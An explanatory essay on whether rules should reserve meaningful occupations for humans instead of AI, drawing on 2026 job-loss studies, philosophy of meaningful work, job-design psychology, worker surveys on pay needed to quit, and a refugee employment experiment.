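# Should AI Be Kept Out of Work People Find Meaningful?

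## What a limit on AI in an occupation would restrict

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in an occupation are rules that reserve some paid work for people, even where a machine could do it as well or more cheaply. Their defenders usually appeal to safety or quality. Another argument is that some people get more from their jobs than pay, and if machines take those jobs, these workers lose something that wages and prices do not measure.

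Suppose a state passes a law requiring every schoolteacher to be a natural person, the legal term for a human being. (California has passed a similar law.) One legislator votes for it because she thinks pupils learn better from a person or are safer with one. Another wants to protect teachers' pay. A third believes teaching is a calling and wants it to stay open to people who feel called.

One bill could aim to protect pupils, teachers' pay and teaching as a calling, but different facts bear on each aim. If careful trials showed that children learned more from an AI tutor, the case based on pupils would be much weaker. The state could address the case based on pay by letting machines teach and paying every displaced teacher a full salary. Neither the trial results nor the salaries would settle the case based on the calling, because a teacher at home on full pay would still have lost the classroom,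 the colleagues and the standing that came with the job. These are part of the non-monetary value of work, meaning whatever a worker gets from a job apart from pay and benefits.

Whether AI should be kept out of meaningful work depends on what the work means to the people who do it, but most actual rules are publicly defended as protecting pupils, patients or clients. Evidence about these rules is therefore hard to apply to the question. Exam results under a law requiring human teachers, for example, would not show whether the law had preserved teachers' sense of vocation. The public defence also deserves some suspicion, because workers whose pay is at stake have a strong reason to emphasise the benefit to pupils.

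### Replacing a worker and helping one

AI substitutes for a person when it does work they used to be paid for and they are no longer needed to do it. It augments a person when it helps them with work they still do and are responsible for. An AI tutor that takes over a mathematics class substitutes for the teacher, while software that drafts exercises for her to choose from and use augments her.

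The distinction is hard to apply, for several reasons that Klinova gives in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, a draft chapter for a handbook on AI governance. The same technology can fall on either side depending on where people use it. Self-driving vehicles displace drivers on ordinary roads, but they can also take people to places too dangerous for a human driver. Early research contributes to applications of both kinds. A product that removes jobs in one firm may create jobs elsewhere by lowering prices, but it may not if a firm with little competition keeps the gain. Comparing a technology with the status quo can also mislead, because nobody knows what other technology the same engineers would have built.

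Companies have also noticed that augmentation sounds better than substitution, and Klinova argues that any firm can claim its AI "augments humans" whether or not it does. Her main example is software that employers buy to monitor their staff. Its makers say it raises productivity, and perhaps it does. But it also lets employers set harsher targets, since an employer who can observe every minute has less need to reward effort with bonuses and decent conditions. Monitored workers may even be supplying the data that trains their replacement. Klinova would have firms publish independent surveys of the affected workers alongside their estimates of the effect on jobs. That seems a sensible minimum for any rule that permits augmentation and forbids substitution, because someone has to decide which of the two a given system does.

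Klinova writes about the direction of AI research, meaning the kinds of AI that companies build. She does not ask for a ban on automating work, and she accepts that some jobs will disappear as long as new and better ones replace them. A limit on AI in an occupation would restrict its use there, without restricting what companies build.

### Kinds of rule

A deployment norm is any rule on where people may use AI, whether a law, a professional code, a contract, a developer's terms of use or a shared custom. A human-only rule is a deployment norm that requires a person to do a given task or hold a given job.

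Custom is the weakest kind of limit. Many people would feel that a machine should not give a eulogy, but only disapproval enforces that custom, and it could fade after a few years of cheap AI eulogies. An AI company's terms of use for its models have more force, because the company can cut off a customer who breaks them. But the company can change the terms whenever it likes, and the customer can go to a rival. A professional code binds the members of an occupation, and their professional body can discipline or expel them for breaking it, but it does not bind a firm that employs no members. A union contract binds an employer, and workers can take a breach to arbitration or court, but it covers only workplaces that signed it and only until it expires. A statute applies to everyone in its territory, carries penalties, and stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down.

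The ranking is rough. A professional code that practitioners are legally required to follow is close to a statute, and a statute that no inspector enforces may matter less than a custom people care about. How strongly a restriction binds is also separate from how widely it applies. One large developer's terms apply to its customers in every country where it sells, while a state's law applies only within that state. Economists use the term leakage for restricted work moving to places, firms or tools that a restriction does not cover.

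An occupational licence, the government permission a person needs to practise, restricts who may work, while an ownership limit, such as a law that only pharmacists may own pharmacies, restricts who may run the business. Neither was designed with AI in mind, and both can leave wide room for it. A licensed professional might legally sign off the output of software that has replaced ten colleagues, and a pharmacist who owns the shop can automate the counter. Only a rule on what machines may do directly addresses replacing workers with AI.

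The wording of a human-only rule matters a great deal, because the rule can apply to a job or to particular tasks. If the law requires one human teacher for each class, a school may still give the planning, explaining and marking to software and leave the teacher to keep order. The teacher would still have a job but might lose the work that made it meaningful. A rule that applied to tasks would prevent that, but it would also dictate which tools teachers may use, even for the parts of the job they hate.

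Even without a limit on AI, government policy affects whether employers automate. Klinova borrows from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig the idea that four forces constrain any activity: law, the market, social norms, and "architecture", the way people have built the setting for the activity. Laws that never mention AI affect the market. When taxes are lower on machines than on wages, automation can be profitable even where the machine costs more before tax, and low interest rates make machines and software cheaper to buy. Some of the replacement of workers that a limit would stop may therefore result from earlier policy, and a government could change the tax rule instead.

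### Five claims behind a limit

The case for a limit, where it rests on the calling, needs all of the following to be true.

1. Some work has non-monetary value. Teachers get something from teaching that they could not simply buy with the same salary from another job.
2. AI removes that value. It does so by taking the job, or by taking the parts of the job that carried the value.
3. Markets do not preserve it. A teacher who loves the work could accept lower pay and so undercut the machine; something must stop that bargain, or make its result a bad one.
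4. A rule can preserve it at an acceptable cost. Pupils, parents and taxpayers pay for a human-only law if machines would have been better or cheaper, and so do would-be teachers whom it keeps out.
5. The rule holds. Schools do not evade it, and families do not leave for tutors beyond its reach.

The case for a limit depends on five claims all being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If someone gave each claim an 80% chance of being true, and the claims were independent, the whole case would have about a 33% chance. The claims are surely not independent. An occupation whose workers care deeply about it may also be one whose customers want a human, which would make a rule easier to keep and perhaps unnecessary. Still, the calculation shows why a moving account of what teaching means to teachers is not enough to justify a law.

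The answers will also vary by occupation. Someone could accept all five claims for primary teaching but reject the first for telemarketing. A person who supports a law reserving teaching for humans because of the pupils needs only evidence about pupils and doesn't have to accept any of the five claims.

### Jobs and AI in late 2026

The claim that AI removes the value of work depends partly on whether AI is removing jobs. So far, the clearest signs of AI-related job losses are among young people, and those signs are disputed.

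*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study, has the most detailed American numbers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month through June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how far current AI can do or speed up their tasks. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three it rose about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose about 6%.

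Two further findings matter for any limit. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. The losses are concentrated where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Where they use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, which is consistent with the distinction between substitution and augmentation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, and there is good reason for that caution. In one version of the comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points once they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, and with further adjustments it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something else may have been hurting jobs for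 graduates, or AI may affect graduate jobs in particular, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged around the pandemic, before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

French evidence is similar. *Generative AI* (October 2026), a study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Departures also fell, and firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported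 a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations. Journal du Net also stressed that jobs people can do from home are the easiest to automate, but in the American data adjusting for remote work barely narrows the gap.

In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). Head Topics reported in November 2026 that youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, as would be expected in a general hiring slump.

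### Why exposure is not job loss

An exposure score describes tasks, and employers hire people. Between the two stand several steps, any of which can break the link.

For AI to reduce employment in an occupation, employers have to adopt it and then need fewer workers. Whether they need fewer depends on how much more customers buy when the product gets cheaper or better. Suppose AI halves the hours that a translation takes. If lower prices lead customers to order twice as much, translators work as many hours as before. If orders rise by only 20%, total hours fall by 40%. The exposure score is the same in both cases. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) describes the same two opposing effects, replacement of workers and higher demand for labour, and concludes that studies cannot yet determine which is larger.

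*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares occupations' AI exposure scores with changes in their employment and wages. The scores measure AI applicability, and researchers built them from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Between 2019 and 2024, employment in the 38 highest-scoring occupations grew by about 4%, and average wages by nearly 22%. Employment in the 35 lowest-scoring occupations fell slightly over the same period.

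Older forecasts did not do much better for individual occupations. Broady and colleagues also used a 2017 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that gave each occupation a probability of automation. Telemarketers and fashion models both had probabilities of 98% or more, but employment fell 51% for telemarketers and rose 131% for models. Results also varied among occupations closer to what people tend to call meaningful. Employment of interpreters and translators, who had the highest Copilot score among the matched jobs, fell 9%, while employment of writers and authors, whose score was nearly as high, rose 4%.

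These figures stop in 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Employment in the high-scoring group had already fallen slightly in the last year of data, from 8.66 to 8.62 million jobs. Genre and Parpais report that French firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, a change from the previous three. The Chicago result is therefore only weak evidence that exposed jobs are safe, though it is good evidence that exposure scores make poor forecasts.

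A rule against dismissing teachers and replacing them with software would protect people whom employers are mostly not dismissing, according to the American and French figures. The loss, which AI may or may not have caused, falls on young people who wanted to enter the occupation and found no opening.

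## What makes work meaningful

The first claim behind a limit is that some work has non-monetary value, and it is usually made about meaningful work. In *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, Bankins and Formosa (2023) use that term for work that a person perceives as having worth, significance or a higher purpose. Non-monetary value is broader and also includes things like pleasant colleagues or a short commute. Their definition leaves open whether the person's perception has to be correct.

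### Feeling and worth

On a subjective account, work is meaningful if and only if the person doing it finds it so, and a questionnaire is the right way to find out. On an objective account, work is meaningful if it is worth doing, so an exhausted nurse who feels nothing on her shifts still does meaningful work.

The usual test case is Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a rock up a mountain for ever. Bankins and Formosa treat his labour as the model of meaningless work because it is boring, repetitive and simple, it benefits nobody, and he did not choose it. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods taking pity on Sisyphus and giving him a passion for rolling rocks, so that the work fulfils him. A subjectivist has to accept that his work is now meaningful, although it still benefits nobody.

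The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that meaning requires a person to care about an activity that is worth caring about. Wolf was writing about whole lives, but Bankins and Formosa apply her view to jobs and count work as meaningful when it is both personally significant and worthwhile. On this hybrid view, a limit on AI would have to protect occupations that meet both conditions, and a survey of workers can only measure the first.

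### Autonomy and contribution

Philosophers also disagree about what the value consists in. Adina Schwartz's *Meaningful Work* (1982) begins with Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker repeats one small operation all day. Schwartz objects that these workers only carry out other people's plans, and that years of this leave them less able to form and pursue their own plans outside the factory. Beate Roessler makes a related argument that work takes up so much of life, and shapes people so much, that a wish for meaningful work is not just one consumer preference among others. Norman Bowie, who draws on Kant, has a longer list of requirements for meaningful work, which Bankins and Formosa reproduce. Workers must enter the job freely, exercise independence in it, develop their rational capacities and earn a wage they can live on.

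Other accounts centre on doing good to others. *The essence of meaningful work* (Progress Focused, 2023) summarises Frank Martela's view that meaningful work is above all work that makes a positive contribution. Martela distinguishes feeling that one contributes from actually contributing, and wants people to keep checking whether the feeling is accurate.

Whether work is meaningful because of autonomy or contribution affects whether keeping AI out would preserve its meaning. Suppose a human-only rule stops a school from buying software that teaches as well as one of its teachers. The rule preserves the meaning of her work if that meaning comes from planning and judging for herself, but it may not if the meaning comes from her contribution, since her pupils would have learned as much without her. She could reply that a contribution is what someone does, not the difference it makes compared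 with the next best option, just as a firefighter saves lives even when a colleague was ready to take her place. That is a reasonable reply, but it might not comfort a teacher who knew that her school still needed her only because of the rule.

### The job characteristics model

Psychologists have mostly studied felt meaning. One of their dominant models comes from Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, who wanted to know which features of a job make people want to do it well for its own sake. Their answer was that a worker is motivated when he learns that he personally has done well at a task he cares about. They traced this to five features of jobs:

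- Skill variety: how many different skills the job calls on.
- Task identity: how far the worker completes a whole piece of work from beginning to end.
- Task significance: how much the job affects the lives or work of other people.
- Autonomy: how much freedom the worker has to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- Feedback: how clearly the work itself shows the worker how well it is going.

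In the model, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes the worker feel responsible for the outcome, and feedback tells the worker what the outcome was. Hackman and Oldham combine the five ratings into a motivating potential score:

Motivating potential score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

*The Job Diagnostic Survey* (Hackman and Oldham, 1974) presents a questionnaire that uses ratings from 1 to 7, so scores can run from 1 to 343. In the study, supervisors' ratings of jobs averaged 4.45 for skill variety, 4.92 for task identity, 6.07 for task significance, 4.70 for autonomy and 5.15 for feedback. The score is the average of the first three ratings multiplied by autonomy and feedback, so a job with these ratings would score 5.15 × 4.70 × 5.15, or about 125. If the employer installed software that dictated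 every step and autonomy dropped to 1, the score would fall to about 27. If skill variety dropped to 1 instead, the score would fall only to about 97.

The score is multiplied by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, so a low rating on either keeps it low, however varied and important the work is. A job with an autonomy rating of 1, the lowest possible, cannot score above 49. A worker who only follows instructions has no reason to take credit for a good result, and a worker who never learns the result can't take credit for it either. Among the other three features, a high rating on one can make up for a low rating on another. Hackman and Oldham give the example of workers who tighten nuts on aircraft brakes. The work takes no more skill than filling boxes with paper clips, but it is much more likely to feel meaningful because lives depend on it.

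Hackman and Oldham's motivating potential score does not measure meaning alone. In their model, autonomy contributes to responsibility and not to meaningfulness, so a job could feel very meaningful and still have almost no motivating potential. Schwartz would disagree, because she thinks a job without autonomy lacks what matters. Hackman and Oldham also treat meaningfulness as subjective. They allow that a job that draws on several of a worker's skills can have enormous personal meaning for him without being important in any absolute sense.

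They tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. Felt meaningfulness had a correlation of 0.64 with both motivation and satisfaction, but only 0.13 with managers' ratings of performance and 0.03 with absence from work. Employees reported meaningfulness, motivation and satisfaction on the same form, which tends to inflate correlations, while the performance and absence data came from managers and company records. The combined score predicted motivation and satisfaction better than any single feature did, which is some support for combining the features but does not show that multiplying them works better than adding them.

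People also differ in how they respond to demanding work. Hackman and Oldham expected workers who want personal growth to gain most from a demanding job, and warned that the same job might make others anxious. A rule that kept every job in an occupation complex would therefore not suit all the workers in that occupation.

### What European workers report

The best evidence on how meaningful people across a whole workforce find their work comes from Nikolova and Cnossen (2020), *What Makes Work Meaningful and Why Economists Should Care about It*. Their main sample is 48,420 employees in 30 countries who took part in the European Working Conditions Survey in 2005, 2010 or 2015. They measured meaning with two questions, which asked how far people feel they do useful work and how far their job gives them a feeling of work well done. They combined the answers into an index from 0 to 100, and the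 median worker scored about 90.

Nikolova and Cnossen's explanation draws on self-determination theory, according to which people have innate needs for autonomy, competence (feeling able to master challenging tasks) and relatedness (caring relationships with others). They measured all three from other survey answers, using questions about help and support from colleagues and bosses for relatedness, for example. They then estimated how much each need contributed to differences in the index, alongside pay, benefits, hours, job security, career prospects and the type of job.

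Autonomy, competence and relatedness together accounted for about 60% of the variation that the statistical model explained, with relatedness mattering most. Income and benefits accounted for less than half a percent. The paper's summary presents the 60% as a share of all variation in meaning, but the model explained only about a fifth of that variation. The three needs therefore account for roughly 12% of the differences in how meaningful workers find their jobs, and pay and benefits for about a tenth of one percent. The model leaves most of the differences unexplained, and they may come from the workers themselves.

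Nikolova and Cnossen stress that these are correlations. People who care about meaning may seek out jobs with autonomy and good colleagues, and people who already find their jobs meaningful may get on better with their bosses.

The result on pay shows that better-paid workers do not find their jobs noticeably more meaningful than worse-paid workers in otherwise similar jobs. It does not show that anyone would take a pay cut for meaning. That depends on reservation pay, the lowest pay at which a worker would still choose a job over the best alternative. *The value of meaningful work*, a University of Groningen report, comes closer to answering that question, as it reports a trade-off between wages and meaning among jobs that offer equal scope for self-realisation.

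People who find their work more meaningful tend to take fewer sick days and want to retire later, but the differences are smaller than Nikolova and Cnossen suggest. They write that people who score ten points higher on the index of meaningfulness take 10% fewer sick days and want to retire two and a half years later. Their own coefficients imply about 4% fewer sick days and a wish to retire about three months later.

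### Are many jobs pointless?

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, *Bullshit Jobs*, that a large and growing share of jobs are so pointless or harmful that even the people who do them cannot justify them, though they have to pretend otherwise. If he was right, AI could take over many jobs without destroying much of value, and limiting AI to protect those jobs would be perverse.

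Graeber thought workers were the best judges of whether their jobs had any point, and he relied on two polls, one of British workers by YouGov and one of Dutch workers by the personnel firm Schouten & Nelissen. He first assumed that between 20% and 50% of jobs were pointless. He later put the share of pointless work as high as 60%, partly by adding jobs that support pointless ones, such as cleaning the offices of a useless firm. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, object that this counts the cleaners' jobs as pointless whatever the cleaners say about them, which contradicts his rule of trusting workers' own judgment.

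Soffia and colleagues tested David Graeber's claims about "bullshit jobs" on the same European survey that Nikolova and Cnossen used. Robert Dur and Max van Lent had already used a different survey, covering 37 countries, and *‘Bullshit’ After All?* (Walo, 2023) later examined American data. The share of workers who consider their jobs useless depends heavily on what the surveys asked.

| Survey | What workers reported | Share |
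|---|---|---|
| Schouten & Nelissen, Netherlands | The job is not meaningful | 40% |
| YouGov, Britain, 2015 | The job makes no meaningful contribution to the world | 37% |
| Walo, United States, 2015 | The job makes no difference to society | about 20% |
| Dur and van Lent, 37 countries, 2015 | The job is not useful to society | 8% |
| Soffia and colleagues, European Union, 2015 | They rarely or never feel they do useful work | 4.8% |

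A contribution "to the world" is a high bar. A hairdresser could say she makes no such contribution and still think she serves her customers well. The European measure sets a low bar, because Soffia and colleagues counted anyone who "sometimes" felt useful as having a useful job. But wording cannot explain the trend, because the question stayed the same while the share of European workers counted as having useless jobs fell from more than 7% in 2005 to 5.5% in 2010 and 4.8% in 2015. Graeber had predicted a rapid rise.

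The pattern across occupations also differed from what Graeber expected. He cited refuse collectors and cleaners as people whose work plainly matters, unlike that of corporate lawyers. In the data, 9.7% of refuse collectors and similar workers and 8.1% of cleaners and helpers felt their work was useless, compared with 1.3% of legal, social and cultural professionals. The share was highest, at 15.2%, among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. Only 1.7% of teachers felt this way, as Graeber would have predicted.

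The American data support Graeber more. Walo covered more than 1,800 workers in 21 types of job, according to HealthDay's *About 1 worker in 5 feels their job makes no difference*, and compared people with the same degree of routine, autonomy and quality of management. Workers in the occupations Graeber had singled out were still more likely to call their jobs useless, except in law. So the type of job seems to matter in the United States, though the share of workers who call their jobs useless is about half what Graeber claimed.

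Soffia and colleagues think bad management explains why people feel useless at work better than bad jobs do. European workers felt more useful when their boss respected them (a correlation of 0.32), when they could apply their own ideas (also 0.32) and when they had enough time to do the work properly (0.29). These are moderate correlations from a single round of interviews, and an unhappy worker may well judge both boss and job harshly. If the explanation is right, though, a kind manager can presumably also make useless work feel useful. The 4.8% figure is then good evidence against Graeber's claim that many people see their own jobs as pointless, but weak evidence on how many jobs are pointless.

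If feeling useful at least sometimes is enough to make work meaningful, about 95% of European employees have meaningful work, so this test doesn't identify particular occupations to protect from AI. A stricter test would have to draw on autonomy, skill or contribution, which philosophers disagree about.

### Adaptation and harmful work

Nikolova and Cnossen acknowledge that workers can adapt to bad jobs and learn to be satisfied with them, and there is little reason to think felt meaning is different. If software took over instruction and left teachers only to keep order, a survey in the first year might show felt meaning collapsing, and a survey five years later might show it restored, because by then some teachers would have lowered their expectations, those who minded most would have left, and new recruits would never have known the old job.

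Following the same people over time, as Nikolova and Cnossen recommend, would separate the teachers who left from those who adapted, but it would not settle whether those who adapted had lost anything. A subjectivist would say that they had recovered, while Schwartz would say that they had lost their autonomy and got used to it. The starting point matters too, because the tasks most exposed to AI may be the ones that workers link with agency and happiness, as *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found.

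Workers can also find meaning in work that does harm. Hackman and Oldham define task significance as a substantial impact on other people, without requiring that the impact be good. Someone who designs cigarette advertising, with varied tasks, freedom in how to do them and weekly sales figures, could score near the top of their scale and might sincerely feel that the work matters. In Wolf's view, that feeling is not enough to make the work meaningful. A law that protected occupations based on how meaningful workers find them would protect the advertiser as well as the teacher.

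To leave the advertiser out, a legislature would have to judge the worth of the work from outside. Even if it may do that, people do not make such judgments consistently. In the 1974 study, Hackman and Oldham had supervisors and outside observers rate some of the same jobs. The two groups largely agreed on how much skill variety a job had (a correlation of 0.89) but not on how significant the work was (−0.14), though the second figure is based on at most 21 jobs.

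## What workers lose besides pay

Surveys can show that people find their work meaningful without showing how much they would mind losing it. A teacher may call her job deeply meaningful and still prefer to stay at home on the same salary. If jobs have value beyond pay, some workers should be worse off without their jobs even with the same income. Researchers have looked for such workers by asking people how much money they would accept to leave their jobs, and by studying people who have no job.

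### The price of leaving a job

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, sets out a simple model of how much money it would take. A worker's wellbeing in a job is αM + N_W. Here M is pay, α (alpha) is the wellbeing that one more unit of money brings, and N_W is the non-monetary value of the job, which Jacobs divides into purpose, company and status. Out of the job, the worker's wellbeing is αT + N_NW, where T is a payment from the state and N_NW is the purpose, company and status that life without the job would offer. The worker is indifferent when the two sums are equal, and solving for T gives:

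T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) ÷ α

T* is the smallest payment for which the worker would leave willingly. Dividing by α turns the difference in non-monetary value into money.

A hypothetical teacher earns $50,000 and gains one unit of wellbeing from each extra $1,000. Her job gives her 30 units of non-monetary value, and life without it would give her 18. The 12-unit difference is worth $12,000 to her, so T*, the income that would fully compensate her for losing the job, is $62,000, or 124% of her pay. If the state replaced only her salary, she would still be 12 units worse off. A colleague on the same pay also gets 30 units from teaching, but he has grandchildren nearby and would get 40 units at home. His T* is $40,000, or 80% of his pay, although he finds teaching as meaningful as she does.

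The same difference determines reservation pay. If each could get $50,000 for staying at home, she would keep teaching for any salary above $38,000, and he would want more than $60,000. These amounts also depend on how much wellbeing extra money brings. If an extra $1,000 brought the first teacher only half a unit, perhaps because she was already rich, her 12 units would be worth $24,000.

### What workers say they would accept

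To estimate T*, Jacobs commissioned the polling organisation More in Common to survey 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, about 2,000 in each, in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind supported the work, and Jacobs is affiliated with both the company and the University of Oxford. His conclusion that replacing people's income may not make up for losing their jobs does not obviously serve a company that sells AI.

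Workers rated how important eight features were to their working lives. Jacobs grouped the features into four kinds and gave each worker a profile based on the kind they rated highest. He also asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60% of their salary, with benefits preserved, and raised the offer in steps of 10 percentage points up to 120%.

| Profile | What these workers rated highest | Share of workers | Median payment to leave, among those who accepted an offer | Median with refusers included | Refused even 120% |
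|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 80% of pay | 90% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging, meeting people | 23% | 70% | 80% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 60% | 70% | 17% |

The shares probably understate workers' interest in pay. About a third of the workers in the table gave their top score to two or three kinds of feature, and Jacobs assigned them to whichever of those the fewest people rated that highly. This often put workers who cared equally about pay and purpose into a non-monetary profile.

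Most workers say they would leave their jobs in exchange for less than they earn now. Just over half would accept 80% of their salary or less, about 65% would accept 90% or less, and about 75% would accept 100% or less. In the model, most workers value life without their present job more than the job itself, leaving pay aside. This is a serious problem for any general limit on AI that rests on what jobs mean to workers. Workers may never receive such an offer, and whether governments should make one is a question about basic income.

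Workers who put purpose first want slightly more than transactional workers. The medians differ by 10 points partly because the offers rose in steps of 10. Adjusted for income, occupation, age and other characteristics, the difference among workers who accepted an offer was only 1.9 percentage points of salary. It grows to between 4.6 and 5.8 points when Jacobs includes the people who refused every offer. On a salary of $60,000, these differences come to roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

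The best evidence of a loss that money would not easily cover is the 20% of workers who refused even 120% of their salary. Jacobs found little sign that they refused because they expected large pay rises. Low earners refused about as often as high earners, and workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least. The 20% figure is probably somewhat high for rich countries because it includes India, where 29% refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. The survey in India was online and reached mostly educated people (77% had degrees and 84% had white-collar jobs).

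The survey answers were hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money that they would in fact take. The question also compares a worker's present job with a guaranteed income plus the freedom to find other work. When Jacobs asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 55% of status-driven workers said they would look for paid work or start a business. If AI had taken over their whole field, those plans might fail, which would lower N_NW and raise T*. The answers could therefore understate what people would lose if AI replaced workers on a large scale.

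Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them, however, asked for less money to leave their jobs. Jacobs cannot tell why, but they may have thought a guaranteed income was a good trade for a job they expected to lose anyway. He also could not measure the loss to young people who wanted to enter an occupation and found no opening, because he asked only people with jobs what they would accept to leave.

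### Why meaningful occupations are hard to list

A human-only rule has to specify the jobs or tasks it covers. If the purpose is to protect meaning, a legislature would presumably start with the occupations whose workers care most about it, but the survey is little help in identifying them. The intrinsic profile fit 38% of professionals, 34% of managers, 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. It fit 32% of people in low-income households and 34% in high-income ones. The share who refused every offer was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers.

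If a law reserved professional work for people and left service and sales work open to AI, it would protect many workers who don't put purpose first and leave out many who do. Purpose comes first for 38 of every 100 professionals, only seven more than the 31 of every 100 service and sales workers.

Someone who supports a list could reply that these categories are too broad. "Professionals" includes teachers, nurses and accountants, and a survey of particular occupations might find larger differences. Jacobs also asked what matters to people at work, not what their jobs provide, so a cashier who wants a sense of purpose but never gets it at work could have an intrinsic profile. Occupations do differ when researchers ask what people get from their jobs. Soffia and colleagues found that labourers were much more likely than teachers to feel useless. But most labourers still felt useful at least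 sometimes, and a list that omitted labouring would exclude all of them.

A more detailed list of occupations would not remove the variation within each one. Some teachers would accept 70% of their pay to leave and others would refuse 120%, but a ban on AI teaching treats them all alike. Offering each teacher a payment to leave would let her choose for herself, but only if she could refuse it and keep her job.

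### Equal money, with and without work

People with jobs differ from people without them in many other ways, so simply comparing their wellbeing proves little. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar.

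They randomly assigned 745 adults, by camp block, to three groups for eight weeks. The control group received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a short survey. The cash group received 450 taka a week for the same survey. The work group also received about 450 taka a week, but earned it through a job that took around two and a half hours a day, three days a week. Workers recorded what 15 neighbours were doing four times a day by marking a sheet of pictures, which didn't require reading.

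Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, and sense of control and stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 standardised units compared with the control group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the control group, in a population where 78% were depressed at the start.

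After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers a real choice about working one more week. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. About 55% chose unpaid work even when they could instead have had 200 taka, roughly an average refugee's savings, for answering a brief survey. The paper's abstract gives the share who would give up cash to work as 66%.

Hussam and colleagues found that people felt worse the more days had passed since they last worked, which suggests that doing the work mattered, not just having a job. Men who worked ranked themselves higher within their families, while men who received only cash ranked themselves lower. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. The researchers found little sign that the benefit of working came from meeting people or serving the community, but they could not rule out either explanation because they had not varied those features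 of the job.

The effect would almost certainly be a different size for teachers or translators in rich countries, and the researchers warn against extrapolating to other settings and kinds of work. The refugees could not legally take jobs in Bangladesh, only 11% had worked in the previous month, and the men spent about two and a half hours a day completely idle. In Jacobs's terms, N_NW was extremely low. The job was also part-time and short, and the employer was kind. Still, the experiment shows that the same amount of money does not always make up for having no work, even among very poor people.

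The study gives less support to protecting particular occupations. The workers counted what their neighbours did. The researchers told them that the information would help charities provide better services, but few people would consider the job a calling. If such a job can help people so much, a large part of what they lose without work may come from having no job at all. A displaced teacher could then recover that part in a different occupation, if she could find one.

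### What employment provides

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda suggested why almost any job might help. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (Susskind, 2023) recounts that by 1932 three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. People borrowed fewer library books and dropped out of political parties, and men without jobs walked more slowly in the street.

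Jahoda later argued that employment has one obvious function, earning money, and five "latent" functions, which are unintended by-products. She thought people need all five to stay mentally healthy and struggle to get them on their own. For instance, people with no fixed demands on their time tend to drift through the day and feel worse as a result.

*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the results of 106 studies of her theory. The gap in the table is how much more of each thing employed people report than unemployed people, in standard deviations. The last column shows how strongly each thing is associated with mental health when the other five are held constant.

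| Function | What it means | Gap | Link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Freedom from financial strain | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Collective purpose | Being useful to others in a shared effort | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Time structure | A regular rhythm to the day and week | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Status | Respect from other people | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Social contact | Regular company outside the family | 0.39 | 0.05 |
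| Activity | Outside demands that keep a person busy | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Each of the six functions had some link with mental health, and together they accounted for 19% of the differences in mental health between people. Money was at least as important as any single latent function, although Jahoda had expected modern welfare states to make it matter much less.

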